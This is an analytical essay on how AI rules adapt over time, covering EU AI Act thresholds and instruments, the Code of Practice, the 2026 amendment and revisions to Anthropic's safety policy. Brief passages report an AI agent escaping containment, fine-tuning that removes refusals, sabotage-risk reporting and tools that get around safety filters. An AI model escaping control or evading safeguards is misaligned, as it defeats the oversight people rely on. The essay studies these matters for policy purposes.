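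California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a "frontier model", with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The fixed date makes it harder for officials to put off the question, and elected legislators keep the final say. But the definitions change only if legislators pass a bill, and they don't have to follow the advice. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold quickly by delegated act, but it has no deadline for doing so. Requiring the Commission to complete a review every year, and then either adopt a delegated act or publish its reasons for leaving the number alone, would combine California's fixed schedule with the EU's faster procedure.

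A threshold could also rise automatically as the largest training runs grow. For example, the rules could cover every new model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. In Epoch's middle scenario, developers would release 11 such models in 2030, few enough for a small regulator to examine. Even in the high scenario, they would release 56.

The drawback is that one company's decision would change the duties of all the others. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If another developer then trained a model five times larger, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 and exempt Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Epoch tentatively puts at 1.5 × 10^26, even though Claude Opus 4 would be no safer than before. A moving threshold also requires regulators to know the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret.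 It is better suited to allocating scarce inspectors than to deciding who must report an accident.

### Judging models individually

Any single numerical threshold will miss some models that matter, so the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, its benchmark results and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Designation could cover a distilled model, or an ordinary one that thousands of companies depend on.

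Designation is slow, however, because officials have to notice the model, gather evidence and defend their decision. A provider has duties as soon as its model crosses the compute threshold, but a designated provider has them only once the Commission informs it. After six months, a designated provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The criteria also need more detail before they can support many decisions. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six studies on topics including safety benchmarks and reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Four months later the Commission had moved the criteria down its list of priorities, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act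 implementation* (2026).

Capability tests would measure what a model can do directly, instead of using compute as a proxy. For example, a regulator worried that a model can break into computer networks can have it attack a practice network and see how far it gets. Developers' own safety policies already tie precautions to the results of such tests. Tests also reflect gains from better training methods and from longer computation at the time of use, which compute thresholds miss.

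But a developer cannot run the tests until it has a model, and by then its own staff may be using that model. Tests are costly for small firms, and a weak result may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full capabilities. The Commission cites simplicity as a reason to keep compute as its first criterion for now, but says it may add benchmarks later.

The most sensible arrangement is to use compute to select which models need testing, and to use the test results to determine which duties apply. The AI Act already contains a version of this, since a provider whose model is above the compute threshold can use test results to argue for an exemption. Below the threshold, though, no provider has to produce test results, and the Commission must identify the dangerous models itself.

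### Covering companies instead of models

Lawmakers can also attach duties to a company rather than to each model above a threshold. A regulator would decide whether the company is a major AI developer and, if so, apply the rules to everything it builds. This removes disputes about when a changed model counts as a new one. It also suits models that a company never releases.

AI agents strengthen the argument. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that the AI Act treats models and systems as things with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. In one of their examples, Anthropic tried having its model Claude run an office vending machine. After Anthropic improved the set-up, the agent did much better in the company's offices, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.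 The model and its training compute were the same in both places, and the difference came from the people around it.

A rule for developers would solve only part of that problem, because the newspaper chose how to use the agent and who could talk to it. Deciding which companies to cover is also difficult. California's strictest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test spares small firms, but a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a very dangerous model and face only the basic duties. A revenue test alone would be worse, since it would cover large insurers that have never trained a model. Spending on AI research would be a better measure, although companies could split it among subsidiaries unless the law counted them together.

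### When a changed model counts as new

The Commission treats changes to a model differently depending on who makes them. If the original provider changes the model, the Commission considers it the same model from the start of its main training run to the end of its use. Each update adds to the model's total compute, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing those risks throughout this period.

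A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats the use of a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. An insurer that trained it on 100 million tokens of old claims letters would use about 1/52,000 of that amount.

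The Commission chose a fraction of the original model's training compute because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more computation than training a small one. A fixed amount would therefore treat people who modify large models more strictly. If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is only about a quarter of the normal figure, so a company that lacks this information faces a stricter test than one that has it.

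The high threshold protects thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. When a modification does, the modifier of most models need only document its own changes, but for models with systemic risk its duties include notifying the Commission and managing the risks. The threshold can miss harmful changes, because extra training that uses a tiny fraction of the original compute can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly raises systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding, but a company relying on the figure would have little reason to expect this.

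Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide on medical treatment, must have a system assessed again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original safety assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Extending a diagnostic tool to a new group of patients would count, but regular retraining within limits that the provider set and documented in advance would not. Most of these rules are not yet in effect, since the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

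### Updates that change how people should use a system

A permitted update can still surprise users. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine cases in which a system answers the same input differently after an update and users cannot tell why. They describe an imaginary hospital system that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and check again. Doctors have only minutes to decide. After eight months, they know how the system usually behaves and which warnings to take seriously.

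The hospitals' scanners then receive new software, and the provider retrains the system on recent scans. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, so the update does not count as a substantial modification. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often. Four days later, a doctor who does not know about these changes follows a recommendation to wait, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can prove that the system met its requirements and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff, but neither can show that anyone told the doctor.

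Ferrario and Hatherley don't want providers to announce every update, because busy staff would stop reading the notices. Their solution is a second, lower threshold. The provider keeps a list of measurements *m* covering matters such as accuracy and robustness, and discloses an update if

Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > ε

where *t*₀ is the time of deployment, *tᵢ* is the time of the update, Δ measures the difference between the two sets of results, and ε is the largest difference that can pass without notice. In the stroke system, a short banner could tell doctors that recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed, while auditors receive the full record.

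Whether the provider sends a notice depends on what it measures. Suppose overall accuracy rises from 91% to 92%, while the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer rises from 30% to 38%. If Δ is the sum of the changes and ε is five percentage points, the total of nine points triggers a notice. A provider that tracked only accuracy would record a change of one point and send no notice. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measurements and limits to each case, and they have not tested the scheme with doctors.

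The comparison with the day of deployment also needs adjusting, because once a system has changed enough since then, every later update triggers a notice, even if it changes almost nothing. Comparing each update with the last version users knew about would avoid this and still catch small changes that add up.

The same problem arises in the insurer's claims department, with less legal protection. If OpenAI retrains the model behind the assistant, the one-third test does not apply, because it covers only changes made by others. An assistant that drafts claims letters is not normally a high-risk system, so the rules on substantial modification don't apply either. OpenAI must keep its technical documentation up to date for companies that build products on its model, but that duty does not cover telling a claims manager that the assistant has become stricter about missing receipts, so the manager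 may find out only when customers complain.

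## Legal means of revising the rules

If the European Commission wanted providers to warn business customers when an update changes how a model behaves, it could choose among several instruments in the AI Act. The table lists them roughly by how much political agreement they need.

| Instrument | Who decides | How long it takes | What it can change | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Commission, after involving the AI Board | About three months for the 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models | How the Commission reads the Act | Nobody has a veto, but EU courts can read the Act differently |
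| Code of Practice | Independent experts draft it with providers and others; the Commission judges whether it is adequate | Nine months for the first version | How signatories show that they comply | Any provider can decline to sign, or withdraw |
| Technical standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | More than three years for the first set | The technical detail of compliance | Member states and the European Parliament can challenge a standard |
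| Common specifications | Commission, with a committee of member states | No fixed time; available only if standardisation fails | The same detail as standards | The committee can block them |
| Delegated acts | Commission | Drafting, then three to six months of scrutiny | Parts of the Act that lawmakers listed in advance | Parliament or the Council can block them |
| Scheduled reviews | Commission | Every year for some parts, every four years for the whole Act | Nothing directly | Nobody needs to, since a review only reports |
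| Full amendment | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months for the 2026 amendment | Anything in the Act | Parliament or the Council can refuse |

Guidelines could include changes in a model's behaviour among the things a provider should document for companies that build products on the model. The Code could add a promise to notify every business customer, but the promise would apply only to signatories. A delegated act could add these changes to the information that providers must give companies building on their models. That requirement would not cover an insurer that only uses ChatGPT, so a legal duty to warn the insurer would take a full amendment.

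The standards have taken far longer than the full amendment of 2026, although one would expect the instruments near the top of the table to be the fastest. Lawmakers passed the amendment largely because the standards were late.

### Guidelines, delegated acts and reviews

The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but they matter because the Commission also enforces the rules on general-purpose models and will usually follow its own interpretation. It can issue guidelines without a vote in Parliament or the Council, but they can still be late. The Act called for guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing on the July amendment by the law firm Paul, Weiss, still describes them as drafts.

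Delegated acts change the text of the law itself. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, either institution can block a delegated act within three months, or extend that period by another three. Lawmakers gave the Commission most of these powers for five years from August 2024. The powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this, and either can revoke them at any time. They cover the list of high-risk uses, the documents that providers must keep and the compute threshold, among other things, but not the Act's bans or fines.

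The Act also sets dates for reviews. Once a year, the Commission must examine whether the bans and the list of high-risk uses need changing, and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole Act. The yearly review does not cover the compute threshold, which helps explain how the Commission could put off that question for so long.

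### How the Code of Practice came about

The AI Act's late additions on general-purpose models include little detail on how a provider should assess and reduce systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that legislators called for a Code of Practice to provide it because formal standards would have taken too long.

Work on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in September 2024. Independent experts chaired the process and wrote three drafts, and more than a thousand participants from industry, universities and civil society took part. The third draft dropped key performance indicators, which could have given the AI Office a way to measure each commitment. It sharpened the commitments on reporting instead, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Its chapters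 on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

The many participants did not have equal influence. The Act assigns the leading role to model providers and a supporting role to everyone else. Near the end of the process, critics complained that several leading American developers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat the complaint, but they do not independently confirm it, because one of the three, Amin Oueslati, had co-written the article that made it. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the text still goes beyond what some developers would do on their own.

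The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. Accexible, which appeared on an earlier version, is no longer listed.

Signing the Code makes compliance easier for a provider, since the Commission then focuses on whether the provider follows it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

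### Updating the Code

The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. It may update the text sooner in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules, and it may propose a simpler procedure for doing so. When the text changes, the Office invites signatories to sign the new version. They can decline, and they can leave the Code at any time.

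This makes it hard to tighten the Code. A stricter version binds only the companies that accept it, and each company can weigh the new demands against the extra paperwork of staying outside. The AI Office's bargaining power depends on making it more burdensome to stay outside, which requires staff to read and follow up on the alternative reports those companies submit.

The July amendment also removed a stronger option, the Commission's power to give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act (a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes). In the preamble, the EU reasons that such approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect. The Commission can still write common rules itself, but only if it finds the Code inadequate, and it has already found the Code adequate.

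Smaller clarifications can come between updates. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, and the Office can issue guidance on particular terms. The EU has also used the same model for a code on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). This second code applies to many more companies, because far more offer AI products than train general-purpose models.

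### Late standards

A provider of a high-risk system can follow a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This presumption protects providers more strongly than the Code does, and companies had counted on it.

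The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. By mid-2026, Gardhouse and colleagues expected them in the last quarter of that year. The committee responsible decides by consensus, and most of its members come from industry. Universities and civil society groups may join, but few have the money or know that they can. If standardisation fails, the Commission can write "common specifications" with a similar legal effect.

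Even finished standards will leave a lot undecided. For example, they will give companies general measures of accuracy and advice on methods, but no minimum accuracy score for putting an AI agent on the market. Minimum scores would make a standard easier to enforce, but it would become outdated sooner, and the committee would need to revise it more often than it has so far shown it can.

### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

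Much of the Code's flexibility comes from two phrases. Providers must choose safety measures that are "appropriate" or consistent with the "state of the art", and justify their choice. The Code lists possible safeguards for AI agents, such as methods of identifying them and tools for monitoring incidents, but doesn't require any in particular. What counts as an adequate measure can therefore change without a formal revision of the Code. For example, the state of the art advances when researchers find a better way to contain an agent during a test.

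Such rules are difficult to enforce. To penalise OpenAI for the escape in July, the AI Office might have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate by the standards of that month. Many of the people who could say what a careful developer would have done work for OpenAI or its competitors. To prevent a low common standard, the Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond accepted practice. But the same companies do much of that research and decide how much of it to publish.

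Providers may also want the Code's wording clarified. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of a single commitment. The commitment covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk and requires that those people have "appropriate resources", including staff, money, information and computing power. The study interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. Producing a study like this for every commitment would be slow, but it would give the AI Office a firmer basis for enforcement.

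An authority also needs more expertise to apply vague terms than precise ones. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in six units in late 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. The Office paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

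The July amendment contains a better model. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems whose providers did not intend this but failed to take "reasonable and adequate" precautions. According to the preamble, precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider can choose the method, but a regulator can test the result by trying to generate the images. This approach would be harder to apply to rare events such as an agent's escape, because even a hundred test runs without an escape would be weak evidence that the precautions work.

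### The Digital Omnibus

By late 2025, the standards were behind schedule and many member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed starting them only after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were ready. Companies would then have had six or twelve months to comply, depending on the type of system, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028.

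Parliament and the Council rejected the trigger and made the final dates fixed. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that talks stalled in late April 2026 over products that already have their own EU safety laws. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

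Some lawyers see this as a sensible adjustment. Without standards, providers would have had to guess what the requirements meant, and in some countries nobody would have been ready to check compliance. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and their enforcement began on schedule. The amendment also tightened parts of the law. Besides the ban on sexual images, it prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes. The Office now supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model. It can inspect companies' premises in the EU and impose daily penalties on those that obstruct it.

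Others see the deal as deregulation. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls it the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation, and says that machinery gained its exemption from most of the Act after lobbying by Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The exemption is narrower than it sounds, because the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. But late standards explain neither the exemption nor the weaker duty on staff knowledge of AI. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now need only take measures to support that knowledge, and under the amended text they need not guarantee any particular level.

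The delay will also have effects after it ends. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, and providers can keep selling copies of them. A software firm that launches a system for pricing life insurance, a high-risk use, in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting the requirements, and would have a reason not to improve it much. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance deadline, in August 2030. The postponement extends this exemption to stand-alone systems launched during the 16 additional months.

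The delay was reasonable, given that the standards did not exist. Lawmakers could have limited its lasting effect by setting a final date for private users too. The delay is also a weak example of adaptive governance, because the EU had mainly learned that its own preparations were late, not that high-risk systems were safer than it had thought. The ban on sexual images is a better example. The Commission's proposal did not contain it, but lawmakers saw a growing harm, added the ban and had it in force within about a year of the proposal.

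### Certainty and democratic control

Frequent revision makes planning harder. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that publication came at the last minute and that organisations may have to revisit their compliance plans. A company that had prepared on time for August 2026 had already spent money that a slower competitor could spend later. If that happens often, firms will learn to wait for the next delay. The fixed dates that Parliament and the Council chose should help if they hold, since a trigger tied to the standards would have left the timing uncertain.

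Leaving the rules alone would not produce certainty either. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI under the Act's risk categories. The study dates from March 2023, before legislators settled the final text, so the share may be lower now. But Gardhouse and colleagues take their examples from the current law. It is unclear, for instance, whether an agent that trains a company's own employees counts as part of a training institution, which would make it high-risk. A guideline that settled such a case would both change how the Commission applies the law and make the law more predictable.

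Easier revision also moves decisions away from elected politicians. Parliament did not vote on the Code, although the Code largely determines what the duty to reduce systemic risk means in practice. Parliament can stop a delegated act but cannot amend it, and needs a majority of all its members to object. If neither Parliament nor the Council reacts within three months, the act takes effect. These checks are adequate for a list of required documents but would be too weak for imposing or lifting a ban, which is why the Act leaves its bans to full legislation.

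But a full vote does not protect the rules from lobbying. The EU exempted machinery through its most democratic procedure, in negotiations under heavy time pressure. The expert-led drafting of the Code drew similar complaints about American developers. In both settings, publishing who met whom and which passages changed afterwards would help more than a different voting rule.

The new bans show that revisions can tighten the rules, despite the worry that they will always loosen them because companies have a stronger interest in each change than the public does. The Act also makes it harder for the Commission to remove a use from the high-risk list than to add one. The Commission can add a use if it is at least as dangerous as those already listed, but to remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.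 Parliament and the Council face no similar condition when they amend the Act.

### Expiry dates

A law with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it, so they have to review it. Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law in 1976, under which state agencies would close on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. More than thirty US states followed. Several later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of work and legislators renewed most agencies anyway.

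For AI, the greater danger is that deadlock would let protections lapse. If the rules on systemic risk expired before Parliament and the Council agreed on a successor, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no duty to report the next escape. Expiry dates are therefore safer on exemptions than on protections. If lawmakers had put one on the exemption for older high-risk systems, providers who wanted to keep it would have had to make their case again, while the requirements for everyone else stayed in force.

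### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product for a limited time under an authority's supervision and with some relief from the normal rules. Under the AI Act, a provider faces no administrative fines for breaking the Act if it follows, in good faith, the authority's guidance and a plan the two have agreed on. It remains liable for harm to others, and the authority can stop the test. The July amendment moved the deadline for each member state to have a sandbox running from August 2026 to August 2027, and it allows the AI Office to set up its own sandbox for systems under its supervision.

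The best evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 where companies could test new financial products. It reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group went on towards a wider launch. The regulator had picked promising firms, so that figure alone is weak evidence that the sandbox helped them. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues made a better comparison in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), using differences in when firms entered. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable firms that had not entered, and they were also more likely to survive.

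These results show that sandboxes help companies, but not whether customers were safer or whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards, which matters more for adaptive governance. Spain offers a small sign that regulators can learn too. It ran an early sandbox for the AI Act with twelve high-risk systems, and in December 2025 its AI agency published practical guides based on the work. But twelve is a small number, and a sandbox suits a product with a defined purpose, such as a tool for sorting job applications. A trial of a general-purpose model would cover only a small part of what people later do with it.

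### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find the cheapest and least intrusive way of meeting the targets. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

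Private regulators are appealing because they could change their methods in weeks and attract experts with salaries that the AI Office cannot pay. The government could concentrate on deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question, and leave the technical methods to the regulators.

The danger is that companies would hire the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's checks to prevent this, but those checks work only if the government can measure the results. For the insurer's assistant, an official could draw a random sample of refused claims each year, have experts reassess them and compare the error rate with the target. But a regulator responsible for preventing a catastrophe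 would have a perfect record until one happened, even if its oversight was poor. The proposal therefore suits frequent, countable harms much better than the systemic risks that prompted the rules on the most advanced models.

### Duties that rise with risk

Rules can also state in advance how they will change if the danger grows. Xavier proposes that each public body sort its uses of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and how easily people can reverse an error, then set "if-then" triggers. A certain ability, pattern of incidents or sign of misuse would automatically lead to stricter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. Automatic triggers leave less room for lobbying at the moment of decision, but officials still have to notice that the condition has been met, and a badly chosen trigger may never go off.

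In November 2026, two EU advisory bodies, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, called for a similar principle in a joint statement. The Commission described issuing a joint statement as an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups recommend letting low-risk uses advance faster, with stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want regulation to evolve with the technology without weakening existing law, and ask Europe to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it.

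The AI Act already lets the Commission act on part of this advice. When the Commission decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list, it must consider how autonomously the system acts and how easily people can correct the outcome. It can add only uses that fall under one of the list's eight existing headings, so it could not classify every highly autonomous agent as high-risk. But one heading covers essential services and already includes the pricing of life and health insurance. The Commission could argue that this heading also covers an agent that refuses health insurance claims without a person's approval.

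The Commission would have to show that wrong refusals do as much harm as the uses already on the list, which requires the kind of evidence claims managers are supposed to collect. A delegated act would then take at least three months, unless Parliament and the Council both approved it sooner. Even if the Commission adopted one tomorrow, the insurer would have no new duties until December 2027.

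## Company safety frameworks and their conditional commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Its core is a set of conditional commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. AI developers began writing these frameworks before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and in February 2026 it dropped the policy's best-known promise.

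### How a conditional commitment works

A complete commitment sets out a capability level, a test for it, the safeguards that the level triggers, and what the company will do if those safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's 2025 rule on chemical and biological weapons had all four:

1. The level was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons.
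2. The test was whether Anthropic could show that a model was still well short of that level, for example by measuring how much it improved people's plans for making a weapon.
3. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to apply a package of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The package includes filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the parameters that anyone needs to run a copy.
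4. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would hold the model back.

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability level that requires them. The company regards the pressure to meet this requirement as one of the policy's successes, because it made several teams finish work they might otherwise have put off.

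A commitment can fail at any of the four points. For example, a weak test can make a model look less capable than it is. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found that some evaluations had not used basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The last point creates a conflict of interest, because the more a pause would cost the company, the more reason its staff have to conclude that the model is still below the level.

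### Revisions from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests that the company specified in advance. Version 2.0, of October 2024, instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from each level, because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains that it had finished the latest round three days late and that the old interval encouraged rushed work.

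Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025. It no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The argument is plausible, but outsiders could not tell whether it was the reason for the change or whether Anthropic had changed the standard because the release was near.

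### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's next level concerned AI research. If a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the framework removed the level.

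| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall promise | No training or release of models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A modest set of measures that Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry |
| Next level for AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
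| Protection against theft by states | Part of a higher safety level that Anthropic would have to reach | A recommendation for the industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied promise to pause | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Public reporting | Reports on the capabilities and safeguards of particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

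Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, and promised to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model above the AI research level but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The second is when every rival with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Risk Reports cover Anthropic's public models and its riskiest internal ones. They describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that are not binding, but Anthropic grades its progress publicly. One goal it set was to build an automated system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside testers it pays to do so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)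 reports that Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early, based on the company's own comparison and judgment.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the level of danger depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of the field, a belief the company profits from.

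The second reason was the conflict of interest described above. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The events of February fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the possibility that Anthropic removed the rule because it was about to apply and would be expensive to follow.

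Some critics saw a broken promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. However, the policy had always allowed exceptions. In 2023, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had reached one of the policy's capability levels, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

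Williams and Freund therefore consider the old promise weaker than many people believed, but they fault Anthropic for failing to correct that belief. The company had benefited from its reputation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. A firm that attracts staff with its safety promises owes them a clearer account of the exceptions than a footnote provides.

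Williams and Freund also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have alarmed governments in a way that a report admitting high risk will not. They warn that other companies might use Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing similar reports. They also argue that Anthropic could have committed to less demanding measures, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a very capable model.

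Even so, they viewed the changes negatively at first but more favourably as they studied them. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exit, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option because the second would tempt the company to argue that its models added little to the existing danger even when they added a lot.

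That temptation remains under the new policy, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing its models with those of its rivals. If it does, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, must approve the Risk Report. The new policy gives a more honest account of what Anthropic will do, but less assurance than before that the company would stop at a certain point.

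### Outside review

Anthropic amended the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose, at least in general terms, each passage it removes from the public version of a report. Unless the Trust requests one, an outside review is required only if a report covers a model above the AI research level and Anthropic has removed so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met.

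The Trust did not use its new power for the August 2026 report, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had already asked METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, to review several reports, though its policy did not require this. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the February report's section on AI research did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

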